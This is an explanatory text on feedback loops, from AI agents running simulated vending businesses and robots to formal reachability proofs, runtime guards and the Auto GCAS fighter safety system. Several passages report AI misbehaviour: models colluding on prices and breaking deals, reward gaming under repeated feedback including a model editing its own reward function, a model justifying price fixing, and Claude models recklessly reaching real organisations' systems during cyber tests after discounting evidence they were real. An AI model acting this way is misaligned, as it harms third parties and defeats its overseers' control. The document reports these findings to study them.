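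In a competitive version that summer, three models ran rival machines and could email one another. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, at $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The models also began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. These models could propose high prices to one another, whereas the Q-learning programs had to find them by trial and error.

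In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) used a harder simulation, giving each agent 20 machines to run for 180 days from a shared warehouse. Orders took three days to arrive, stock expired, and every visit to a machine cost money. They tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, but not Anthropic's Opus models. Four of the five earned less than a conventional program that managed stock by fixed rules. The agents had trouble using feedback to improve their policies.

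The task is difficult partly because the agent's own decisions affect the sales figures it learns from. In AutoVend, a product with fewer than five units on the shelf attracts fewer buyers, and the agent never sees how many customers left without buying. If an agent puts out only two units of a drink, the drink's appeal falls to 40% of normal and sales drop. An agent that reads this as low demand may stop ordering the drink, and its records would then seem to support that decision.

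According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of seven real vending machines. People restock these machines for a fee, and customers can send the agents requests. Real customers are less predictable than simulated ones. Futurism describes an agent at a newspaper's office that started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and ran out of money.

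### A robot that passes the butter

In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray. The model chose simple actions such as driving half a metre, turning or taking a photograph, and conventional software controlled the motors. The six tasks included finding a parcel, working out which bag held butter, and delivering the butter to someone. Each model attempted each task five times.

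The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of attempts, while people steering the robot through the same tools completed 95%. All the models failed when the recipient had moved from the place marked on the map and the robot had to notice this and ask where they were. These models are now several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do.

One failure looks like the overcorrection of a badly tuned controller. To get a better view of a bag, Claude Opus 4.1 turned the robot 45° right, which put the bag out of sight. It then turned the robot 90° left twice, leaving it 135° to the left of its original heading, before abandoning the attempt and heading back to base. The model had to estimate the bag's angle from photographs, whereas a conventional controller would have received the angle as a number and turned the robot to reduce it.

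Gathering information can be dangerous in a closed loop. In some tests, the model drove the robot towards stairs to photograph them as a warning, and the robot went over the edge because the model controlled small movements poorly.

During early development, a charging dock broke while the battery of a robot controlled by Claude 3.5 Sonnet was low. The harness kept repeating the instruction to dock, and every attempt failed with the same error. The model's replies began as sensible fault reports, but by about the twentieth attempt they had become mock system crashes, and later a musical about docking. The instruction and the readings barely changed, so the escalation most likely came from the model's growing record of its own replies. Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce this escalation in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis after each failure.

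### Gaming a task through repeated feedback

Repeated feedback can also lead a model to game its task. *Honesty to Subterfuge*, a 2024 study, tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-preview and o1-mini, none of which the researchers had trained to cheat. Each model attempted a task, received feedback, reflected on it and tried again, with its earlier attempts still in context. This process sometimes led the models to game the task, although it did not change the models themselves.

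Repetition alone makes a model more likely to find a cheat. If a model finds one in 1% of independent attempts, its chance of finding one at least once in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. The feedback then marks the cheat as a success, which makes the model more likely to use it again. A test that gives a model only one attempt would usually miss the problem. When the researchers trained GPT-4o mini further on successful outputs from this process, it edited its own reward function in very rare cases.

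Newer models still have related problems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had justified price fixing in a business test, though the model had earlier called it unethical. Repeated feedback is only one possible cause. Anthropic also said that reward gaming in training becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

### Simulations that were real

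The same report examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' task was to break into fictional targets. They were told there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

In the W, S, R scheme, the testers' belief that the tests were isolated was a false environment assumption. The same actions would have been harmless in a sealed test. Because the testers had also written the assumption into the models' instructions, it could influence what the models did, whereas a false assumption about a house has no such effect on a thermostat.

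Anthropic at first judged the incidents closer to operational failures because the models had apparently mistaken the real internet for part of the simulation. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that they had also discounted evidence that the internet was real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Claude Mythos 5 concerned the company most. Separate copies of this model, shown each tool result from its run in isolation, classed 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgement for about 1% of its actions.

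The model's answers also changed as the run went on. Researchers paused the record at different points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it had committed to a harmful plan, up to 88% of its replies acknowledged that they might. This share fell to around 15% within about 200 further actions, and later to nearly zero. It rose again to about 40% after the harness condensed the context a second time, which suggests that the accumulated record had been affecting the model's judgement.

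To measure this effect more directly, researchers ran a further experiment in which they added a reminder that the model should touch only the systems named in its task. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in the context, and in 40% when three of the model's own turns came after it. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied in depth.

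Clear enough evidence could still change the model's actions. When researchers added a line stating plainly that one of the systems was on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Weaker evidence made the model more likely to mention possible harm but had no clear effect on what it did.

Anthropic believes that properly isolating the tests would have prevented the incidents. Isolation would have made the testers' assumption true, but the models would still have tended to discount evidence. In a simulated reconstruction, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took the action only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which in this case was true,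 so Anthropic is cautious about what the figures imply for real systems.

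## Computing every state a loop can reach

A test follows one run of a loop, so it doesn't show what happens in runs that start from other states. For some loops, engineers can instead compute the *reachable set*, which contains every state the loop can reach from a given set of starting states. If the set contains no unsafe state, no run of the modelled loop from those starting states will enter one.

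### Enclosing the loop step by step

The calculation needs the closed-loop equation x′ = f(x, π(h(x)), w), a set of starting states and a set of unsafe states. It then goes as follows:

1. Take the set of starting states.
2. Work out where one step of the loop could take any state in the set, under any allowed disturbance, and enclose the results in a simple shape such as a box.
3. Check whether the box overlaps the unsafe states.
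4. Repeat from the new box, for as many steps as the analysis has to cover.

The exact reachable set usually has a complicated shape, so most tools compute an *enclosure*, a simpler set that is guaranteed to contain it. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives a short argument that this is sound. The first enclosure contains every starting state. If each later enclosure contains every state that one step could produce from the enclosure before it, then every state the loop could reach at a given step is in that step's enclosure.

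If no enclosure touches an unsafe state, the loop is safe for the period covered. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may include unsafe states the loop can actually reach, or only extra states that the enclosure added.

How much extra space the tool includes depends on how it calculates. Suppose the error x starts between −1 and 1, and a controller halves it at each step by adding u = −0.5x, so the next error is x′ = x + u. A program that records only the range of each quantity adds [−1, 1] for x to [−0.5, 0.5] for u and gets [−1.5, 1.5] for x′. This range is too wide because it allows x = 1 and u = 0.5 to occur together, although u is always −0.5 when x is 1. Substituting the controller's rule gives x′ = 0.5x, so the true range is [−0.5, 0.5].

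Repeating the calculation makes the difference worse:

| Step | Largest possible error, separate ranges | Largest possible error, true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 3.38 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 7.59 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 57.7 | 0.001 |

The first calculation is sound, since the true range always lies inside the computed one. But it is useless, because it makes a loop that halves its error at every step look as if it might diverge. It treats the action and the error as independent, but feedback works because the action depends on the error.

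### Tighter enclosures

The obvious remedy is to keep u written in terms of x. A neural network has no formula as simple as −0.5x, but a tool can often bound its output between two straight lines. Suppose the network's output is within 0.1 of −0.5x for every x in [−1, 1]. Then x + u is within 0.1 of 0.5x, so its enclosure is [−0.6, 0.6]. Treating the ranges of x and u separately would give [−1.6, 1.6].

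*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a widely used tool finds such lines automatically. The tool breaks the network and the plant's equations into elementary operations, puts one line above and one below each operation whose graph isn't straight, and combines the lines by working back from the output to the input. Many networks use an operation called *ReLU*, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For inputs between −1 and 1, ReLU never falls below zero or rises above the line (x + 1)/2. At x = 0, the upper line is half a unit too high.

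Splitting the inputs at zero removes this error, because the ReLU is a straight line on each side. Splitting helps with plain ranges too. If a program cuts [−1, 1] into n equal pieces and handles each separately, its bound on the error after one step of the example is 0.5 + 1/n. The bound is 1.5 for one piece, 0.75 for four and 0.55 for twenty.

A tool using *branch and bound* computes bounds for the whole set, drops any piece it has proved safe, splits the rest and repeats. According to Li and colleagues, a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once.

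Many tools replace a curve with a polynomial instead of straight lines, and add an allowance for the error. The usual choice is a Taylor polynomial, which matches the curve closely around one point but can be far off elsewhere. Xie and Alanwar enclosed the bell-shaped curve 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1 using polynomials of degree 10. The Taylor enclosure was 30 million times wider than the curve's true range. An enclosure based on a Chebyshev polynomial, which fits the whole interval, was 1.3 times as wide as the true range.

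This matters for controllers that blend smoothly from one mode to another. A Taylor polynomial can cover a narrower set of states when the blend is sharper, and the set is narrowest where the controller changes modes. In some of their closed-loop tests, changing the polynomial alone changed the result from "unknown" to proved.

### Forwards from the start or backwards from danger

A *forward* analysis begins with the starting states and follows the loop through time. A *backward* analysis begins with a target, such as the set of all collisions, and looks for the states that could have led there. If none of them is a possible starting state, no collision can happen.

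With disturbances, a state can have several possible futures, so "leads to the target" can mean either that the state is certain to reach the target or that it might. Suppose x′ = 0.5x + w, where w can be anything between −0.1 and 0.1, and the target is [−0.3, 0.3]. Every state within 0.4 of zero is certain to reach the target in one step, and every state within 0.8 might. If the target is a goal, the analysis may count only the states that are certain to reach it, but if the target is a danger, the analysis has to count every state that might.

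The permitted errors also differ between dangers and goals, as Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) explain in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*. Overestimating the set of states that may reach a danger is safe, though it may cause false alarms. For a goal, the analysis can underestimate the set but must not overestimate it, because an overestimate could include states from which the system fails to reach the goal.

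Backward analysis can save work when only a small fraction of the possible states are dangerous. But a neural network is hard to run in reverse because very different inputs can produce the same output.

### The ACAS Xu prototype

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft, the *intruder*, comes near, the system issues one of five advisories each second: a weak (1.5° per second) or strong (3° per second) turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn.

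The system's designers first computed a large table of advisories. Researchers then trained neural networks to reproduce the table in a thousandth of the space. This early prototype has 45 small networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons. It uses a different network for each combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft are at the same altitude (nine values).

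The networks became a standard test problem for verification research, but most early work checked open-loop properties. One such property is that the network will order a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. A network can have this property and still cause a collision, because safety also depends on how the aircraft moves and on what the system orders in the following seconds. Open-loop driving scores have a similar weakness.

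Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop under conditions as favourable as they could make them. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows every advisory exactly and immediately. Because these conditions are a special case of real flying, a collision under them counts against the networks, but a proof of safety would not extend to noisy sensors or an intruder that turns.

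The analysis ran backwards from every *near mid-air collision*, in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. Bak and Tran divided these states into small cells and, for each cell, did the following:

1. For a given advisory, run the equations of motion back by one second to find where the aircraft would have been.
2. Run the networks forwards on those earlier states, and keep only the states in which they would really have issued that advisory.
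3. Repeat from the states that remain.

If no states remain, the loop cannot reach that cell. If a remaining state has the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, beyond the system's operating range, then an ordinary encounter can end in a near-collision. The networks only run forwards, which avoids the usual difficulty of backward analysis.

Bak and Tran rounded the state before passing it to the networks, to limit how many states they had to check. They first rounded positions to steps of 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5°, which gave 1,267,200 cells. This *quantised* system behaves slightly differently from the original, so they replayed each dangerous path on the original networks. If the original was safe on that path, they used finer steps and searched again.

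#### What the search found

The search usually found a near-collision in less than a minute, and the original networks also produced it. In one case, a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but could not get out of the way in time. A longer operating range might prevent this.

In a more worrying case, the aircraft was flying at 114 feet per second and an intruder was approaching from behind at 1,100. The aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and their starting positions and speeds imply that they would have passed about 4,250 feet apart if neither had turned. But the system ordered a weak right turn while the intruder was still more than 54,000 feet away, then ordered only right turns for the next 54 seconds. This turned the aircraft almost 90°, back into the intruder's path, and the two came within 254 feet of each other.

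In a third case, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn shortly before the near-collision. At that moment the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft, and the network's input for its direction jumped from −180° to +180°, from one end of its range to the other, although the physical situation had barely changed. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause.

#### A proof for fast aircraft

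Since many of the failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With finer rounding, they proved the quantised system safe for every intruder speed and direction in its operating range. The proof involved 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. The proof failed between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and they found a near-collision in the original system at 964.

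The proof applies to a narrow range of conditions. Those speeds are 680 to 820 mph, close to the speed of sound, and few unmanned aircraft fly that fast. The proof covers only the version that rounds its inputs, though a manufacturer could choose to install that version. It also checks for collisions only once per second, and two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second could cross the whole 1,000-foot width of the danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran say standard methods could cover the time between checks by enlarging the sets.

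#### Comparison with random simulation

Earlier researchers had assessed the networks with 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran a hundred batches of that size under their own ideal conditions, drawing starting states at random from the whole operating range. When the aircraft were at the same altitude throughout, each batch contained about 17 near-collisions. When they started at different altitudes, about one near-collision occurred in every 14 batches.

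Random simulation would therefore have revealed that the system was unsafe, but not how widely:

| | 150 million random runs | Backward analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest own speed in a near-collision, same altitude | 452 ft/s | 882 ft/s |
| Fastest own speed in a near-collision, different altitudes | 343 ft/s | 964 ft/s |
| Slowest intruder in a near-collision, same altitude | 928 ft/s | 390 ft/s |

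An engineer with only the simulations might have declared the system safe for any aircraft flying faster than 500 feet per second.

Simulations measure how often collisions happen, which the backward analysis does not. No system can guarantee safety against a faster intruder that chases the aircraft, so developers usually compare the number of near-collisions with and without the system. By that measure, a system can be a clear improvement and still cause some collisions that would not otherwise have happened. The backward analysis finds such cases. Its results don't establish whether later versions of ACAS Xu are safe, because the networks analysed were an early prototype.

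### What newer tools can solve

Researchers compare closed-loop verification tools each year at a friendly competition called ARCH-COMP. The 2026 competition tested four tools on 12 benchmark problems with neural-network controllers, according to the workshop's collected abstracts, *ARCH26* (2026).

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) gives detailed results for a new tool, CLIPPER, on the 12 problems from the previous year. CLIPPER treats the whole run as one calculation in which the controller and plant alternate, so it can track how later states depend on earlier ones. When its bounds are too loose, it splits the range of a neuron or of a state, including intermediate states in the run. For the same number of pieces, splitting intermediate states gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting states.

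Some of its results show what size of problem is now practical:

| Problem | Numbers in the state | Time steps | CLIPPER's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s |
| Aeroplane | 12 | 20 | 14.6 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79 s |
| Navigation, first version | 4 | 30 | 865 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | not solved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | not solved |

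CLIPPER solved ten of the twelve problems, and the next best tool, CORA, solved eight. In four of the ten, including the aeroplane, the requirement was false, so "solved" means that CLIPPER computed the reachable set. No tool in the comparison solved the quadrotor or the spacecraft. The spacecraft's state has only four numbers, so size alone does not determine how hard a problem is. CORA was several times faster than CLIPPER on the unicycle and navigation problems. The set of possible states rotates as these vehicles turn, and CLIPPER's upright boxes fit a rotated set badly.

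Combining forward and backward analysis can also save time. FaBRIC, the method that Akinwande, Katz and colleagues propose, runs forwards from the start for most of the period and backwards from the target for the last few steps, then compares the two sets where they meet. For the unicycle with its largest controller, forward analysis alone took 2,928 seconds, while FaBRIC took 793 seconds to check both that the vehicle reached its goal and that it avoided danger. But FaBRIC took several times longer than forward analysis on an easy problem and about twice as long on attitude control, so an engineer would have to try both methods.

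*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) computes exact reachable sets for loops whose controllers are recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. Each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative adds a yes-or-no variable to the computation. If users cap the number of these variables, the method encloses the remaining ReLUs more loosely. The method also models the plant as a recurrent network, trained to imitate the real one, so the sets are exact for the imitation.

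### Allowing for errors in sensing

Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, but many machines rely on a network that estimates their position from camera images. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) assume that the error in such an estimate always takes the worst value within given bounds. For each point on a grid of states, they compute how close to failure the machine could come. The states from which it could fail make up the backward reachable set.

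Lin and colleagues applied this to an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second, which must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from a camera on the wing. They measured the network's errors on simulated images and set bounds that covered a chosen share of them. Starting on the centreline, the aircraft was safe for 20 seconds with bounds that covered up to 99.68% of the errors.

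About one error in 300 was therefore larger than the proof allows. One such error would not necessarily put the aircraft off the runway, because the calculation assumes the worst error at every moment. But the bounds came from flight simulator images, and errors could be larger with a real camera on a wet evening.

The same calculation can help designers choose a controller. With bounds covering 99.7% of the errors, the original controller could fail, but others with different gains could not. Setting the gain on sideways position too high was dangerous because the aircraft overcorrected when its position estimate was wrong.

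Lin and colleagues also studied a rover that navigates in the dark, where its position estimate gets steadily worse until it turns on its headlights. For comparison, they simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from each starting point, but these missed many of the unsafe states. The simulation results had already settled after a tenth of the runs, so more runs would probably have added little. Random errors tend to cancel out over a run, but the dangerous case occurs only when they keep adding up in the same direction.

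In a simpler test with one obstacle, an older tool that propagates enclosures gave unsafe sets 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as those from the grid. The ratio grew with the time covered because the overestimate from each step carried over into the next.

### Cost and dimension

The grid that gave the tighter answer becomes impractical for larger systems. The taxiing aircraft's state has three numbers, and 101 grid values for each make about a million points. A state with 12 numbers, like the quadrotor's, would need about 10²⁴. Tools that use enclosures avoid a full grid, but they have a similar problem if they need to split every number's range. Splitting each range into 20 pieces gives 400 boxes for a state of two numbers and about 4 × 10¹⁵ for one of 12. Good tools split only where it helps, which delays this growth but doesn't prevent it.

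Engineers can sometimes narrow the range of states they have to analyse. ACAS Xu's advisories depend only on where the aircraft are relative to each other, so Bak and Tran could treat every collision as happening at the same point, with the intruder flying due east.

### Systems that no general method can decide

Another limit remains however fast the computer is. A *hybrid system* combines continuous change with switches between modes, as a thermostat and its house do. For hybrid systems in general, reachability is *undecidable*, which means that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every such system, whether it will reach a given state.

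A hybrid system can act as a computer. A quantity x can store a whole number n as x = 2⁻ⁿ. Halving x adds one to n, doubling x subtracts one, and x = 1 means that n is zero. Two such counters, with modes that determine what happens next, are enough to run any computer program. If one mode means that the program has finished, a procedure that could always tell whether the system reaches that mode could also tell whether any given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

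This result rules out a method that works for every system, but many particular systems have short proofs. The heated room on a 50 °F day is one of them. Whenever the furnace runs for the next five minutes, the last reading was below 66 °F, so the next is below

66 + 2 − 0.04 × (66 − 50) = 67.36 °F

Whenever the furnace is off, the last reading was above 64 °F, so the next is above

64 − 0.04 × (64 − 50) = 63.44 °F

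In this range the room always warms when the furnace is running and always cools when it is off, so it can't fall below the lower limit with the furnace on or rise above the upper limit with it off. Once the room is between 63.44 and 67.36 °F, it stays there for as long as the weather holds. A set of states that a closed loop never leaves once inside is called an *invariant set*. Finding one proves safety for all time, whereas step-by-step enclosures cover only the steps computed. For more complicated systems, engineers can look for a *barrier function*, a formula whose value marks the edge of such a set.

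The construction with counters also needs quantities of unlimited precision, which no physical machine has. In practice, engineers are more likely to run out of computing time or get the answer "unknown".

### Dependence on the model

Every reachable set depends on the equations and bounds used to compute it. On a 10 °F day, the room settles at 60 °F, well outside the range proved for a 50 °F day. Similarly, a proof about MCAS that assumed accurate angle-of-attack readings would not have applied to either 737 MAX crash.

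Even with a good model, the calculation may not match the machine exactly. The CLIPPER proofs treat continuous motion as a series of steps, so they apply only to the stepped version. Xie and Alanwar describe how to add a bound on the difference between the two versions at each step, and another for the time between steps. These bounds require equations for the plant, but engineers often have only measurements or a simulator.

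These methods are even further from being able to verify language-model agents. The controllers verified here are small networks acting on states described by a few numbers, whereas nobody has equations for how people will respond to an agent's messages.

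## Guards that keep a running system inside safe limits

To compute a reachable set, engineers need a model of the whole loop, including the controller. When the controller is too large for this, or changes too often, they can leave it unverified and add a *runtime guard*, a simple, verified component that overrides the controller's next action if that action would take the machine out of a safe set. The controller may still do things nobody specified, but only within the limits the guard enforces.

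A guard also shortens the list of environment assumptions. The safety part of the requirement R now depends on the guard and what it uses, such as the brakes and a distance sensor, rather than on how the main controller works.

### The last moment to brake

Once the heated room's temperature is between 63.44 and 67.36 °F, it stays there, but this invariant set depends on the room's particular thermostat. A guard has to work with any main controller, so its designers look for a set in which every state has at least one action that keeps the machine inside. The guard then blocks any action that would take the machine out of the set.

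This set is usually smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle 30 metres away, and its brakes can slow it at 5 m/s². It has not hit anything, but it needs 40 metres to stop, so it will reach the obstacle at 10 m/s even with full braking.

Write d for the distance to the obstacle, v for the speed and a for the strongest deceleration the brakes can give. The stopping distance is v²/(2a), which leaves a margin of

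h = d − v²/(2a)

The car can still stop in time as long as h ≥ 0. At 20 m/s, with a braking deceleration of 5 m/s², h reaches zero at 40 metres, so full braking must begin by then. If sensing and computing take half a second, the car travels another 10 metres before the brakes respond, so the guard must act by 50 metres.

The 50-metre figure is based on the car holding a steady speed during the delay. If the main controller is accelerating at 3 m/s², the car reaches 21.5 m/s before the brakes respond, and the guard must act with about 57 metres left.

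### Control barrier functions

A guard that waits for the last moment and then brakes fully is abrupt. A *control barrier function* lets it restrict the main controller gradually. This is a function h of the state that is zero at the edge of the safe set and positive inside it. In every safe state, at least one available action must also satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is a function that the designers choose. It is zero when h is zero and rises with h.

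The condition limits how fast the margin h can shrink, and the limit tightens as h gets smaller. At the edge of the safe set, where h = 0, the condition becomes dh/dt ≥ 0, so the margin can't shrink any further. The system therefore can't leave the safe set, because h would have to fall below zero.

With the simplest choice, α(h) = ch for some constant c, the condition guarantees that

h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−ct)

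The right-hand side approaches zero but never reaches it. If c is 0.5 per second and the margin starts at 20 metres, at least 7.4 metres remain after two seconds and 1.6 metres after five.

For the car, let u be the deceleration. The distance shrinks at the rate v and the speed at the rate u, so dh/dt = −v + vu/a. Putting this into the condition gives

u ≥ a(1 − ch/v)

The table applies this rule at 20 m/s with c = 0.5.

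| Distance | Margin h | What the guard allows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | Acceleration of up to 2.5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 m | Steady speed or braking |
| 60 m | 20 m | Braking of at least 2.5 m/s² |
| 50 m | 10 m | Braking of at least 3.75 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 m | Full braking |

If the main controller's action meets the condition, the guard passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes the nearest action that does.

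The choice of h matters. The plain distance, h = d, would not work, because at d = 0 a moving car has dh/dt = −v, which no brake can change instantly. A suitable h is easy to find for the car because the best response is always to brake. For more complicated machines, *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) warns that functions of this kind are "often difficult to construct in practice".

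A guard's model can also be wrong. If the road is wet and the brakes can manage only 3 m/s², the car now needs 67 metres to stop. A guard that starts braking 40 metres from the obstacle, as the dry-road formula allows, lets the car hit it at 12.6 m/s, about 45 km/h.

Engineers deal with this by designing for bad conditions. They can set a to 3 m/s² and subtract the largest expected sensor error from d. The guard then intervenes at 67 metres even on dry roads, 27 metres earlier than necessary. Each allowance makes the guard interfere more often with a controller that is working correctly. Engineers also have to limit these allowances, because on ice that permits only 1 m/s², the car would need 200 metres to stop.

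### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the *Simplex architecture* in the 1990s for running complex or experimental controllers safely. It replaces the main controller completely when necessary, instead of adjusting its actions. It works like this:

1. The main controller proposes an action. It can be a neural network or a new piece of software, and engineers do not have to prove anything about it.
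2. A backup controller stands ready. It does only what safety requires, such as braking to a stop, so it is simple enough to verify.
3. Before the machine goes into use, engineers compute the *recovery region*, the states from which the backup can keep the machine safe despite any allowed disturbance.
4. In every cycle, a monitor works out where the machine could be by the next cycle if the proposed action went ahead. If all those states are in the recovery region, the action goes ahead. If any of them is not, the backup takes over.
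5. The main controller gets control back once the machine is well inside the region again.

The safety argument doesn't depend on how the main controller chooses its actions. If the machine starts in the recovery region, then in each cycle either its next state is also in the region, or the backup takes over from a state it can handle.

The monitor has to check the next state, because checking the present one can be too late. If it checks every half second, a car travelling at 20 m/s can still stop when it is 45 metres from an obstacle, but by the next check it is 35 metres away and too close to stop.

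The computed recovery region can safely be smaller than the true one, but never larger. Akinwande and colleagues compute such an underestimate for loops with neural-network controllers. Their method computes a box containing every state that could lead to a chosen target, then shrinks the box around its centre until every state left in it is certain to reach the target. In a Simplex design, engineers could compute such boxes in advance, so the monitor only has to check whether a state lies inside one.

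#### Oscillation between the guard and the main controller

A guard that switches between two controllers can make a loop unstable, even if each controller works well on its own. Suppose a drone must stay above 10 metres, but its faulty main controller keeps lowering it at 1 m/s. The backup raises it at 2 m/s. If the guard returns control to the main controller as soon as the drone is above 10 metres, the two controllers alternate almost every cycle.

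The usual remedy is to return control later, for example at 14 metres. The drone then repeatedly climbs for two seconds and sinks for four. Control switches less often, but the drone is now in a limit cycle that neither controller's rule describes.

A barrier function avoids the switch. If h is the drone's height above 10 metres, the guard limits the descent rate to ch, with c = 0.5 here. The drone slows down below 12 metres and settles just above 10. Delay can make this guard fail too, because it is then responding to an old measurement. The loop stays stable for delays of up to about 3.1 seconds, but the drone dips below 10 metres once the delay exceeds 1/(ec), where e is about 2.718, which is about 0.74 seconds here. A guard therefore needs a stricter limit on delay than stability alone requires.

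A main controller with integral action keeps adding up the error while the guard overrides it, then responds more strongly when it regains control. To avoid this, engineers can freeze the sum during an override, but that means changing the main controller, which the Simplex design was meant to leave alone.

#### Stopping in a bad place

Many backups stop the machine. This works for a robot arm in a cage, but a car that stops on a railway crossing could be hit by a train, and an aircraft can't stop in flight.

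Engineers can define the safe set by where the machine ends up. For example, a car's backup controller might have to bring it to a lay-by. If the next one is 500 metres ahead, the backup has to steer through traffic for 25 seconds at 20 m/s, whereas braking to a halt would take four seconds. It also needs working cameras and a map throughout. Requiring a safer destination therefore makes the backup more like the complicated controller it was supposed to replace.

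A backup that moves the car can also do harm. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The taxi stopped, but its software mistook the collision for a side impact and pulled towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

### Auto GCAS

The best field evidence for guards comes from fighter aircraft. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has much the same structure as Simplex, except that the main controller is the pilot. It was built because pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground, for example after blacking out in a hard turn or losing track of which way is up. US Air Force F-16s had 34 such crashes between 1992 and 2004, killing 24 people, according to Fabara of the Air Force's 412th Test Wing.

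*Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) cites a Defense Department analysis which found that the rate of these crashes had not changed despite several ground-warning systems. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and pilots who get too many false ones switch the system off.

#### How it decides

Auto GCAS uses the navigation system to locate the aircraft on a digital terrain map. It projects the flight path, builds a profile of the ground nearby and compares the two. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, then returns control to the pilot as soon as the danger has passed. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the pilot can also override the system.

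Niedober and colleagues list the system's three design principles as doing no harm, not impeding the pilot and avoiding collisions. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, states the second principle strictly, saying that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision.

To find out what counts as too early, engineers had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up at the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed the engineers whether they had pulled up sooner or later than intended. The tests showed that time was a better measure than minimum height, which earlier work had looked for. Pilots accepted a recovery if it was aggressive and began no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could still clear the ground.

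Those 1.5 seconds became the error budget for the whole system. The guard has to act earlier to allow for any inaccuracy in the map, the navigation or the predicted pull-up, and these allowances together must fit within the 1.5 seconds. An aircraft losing height at 200 m/s descends 300 metres in that time.

The first version, in 1984, used a radar altimeter and covered only some flight conditions. The digital map came in the early 1990s. A test project in 2010 carried out more than 2,000 automatic recoveries, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*. Engineers later adjusted the path predictions, height buffers and recoveries to protect pilots in more situations and reduce unwanted activations.

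#### Saves

The system entered service on Air Force F-16s in late 2014. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop it, credits it with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Neither source is dated, so the counts may differ because one is older.

Calling an event a "save" means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, and in some cases the pilot might have recovered without help. There is little doubt about one case, in which a student pilot blacked out during a high-speed manoeuvre and the F-16 headed for the ground. Auto GCAS began to roll the aircraft upright and pull up. The student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder.

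AFRL also says the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths caused by flying into the ground. We can't confirm that figure from the saves alone, because calculating a success rate also requires knowing how many equipped aircraft still crashed this way.

#### Unwanted activations

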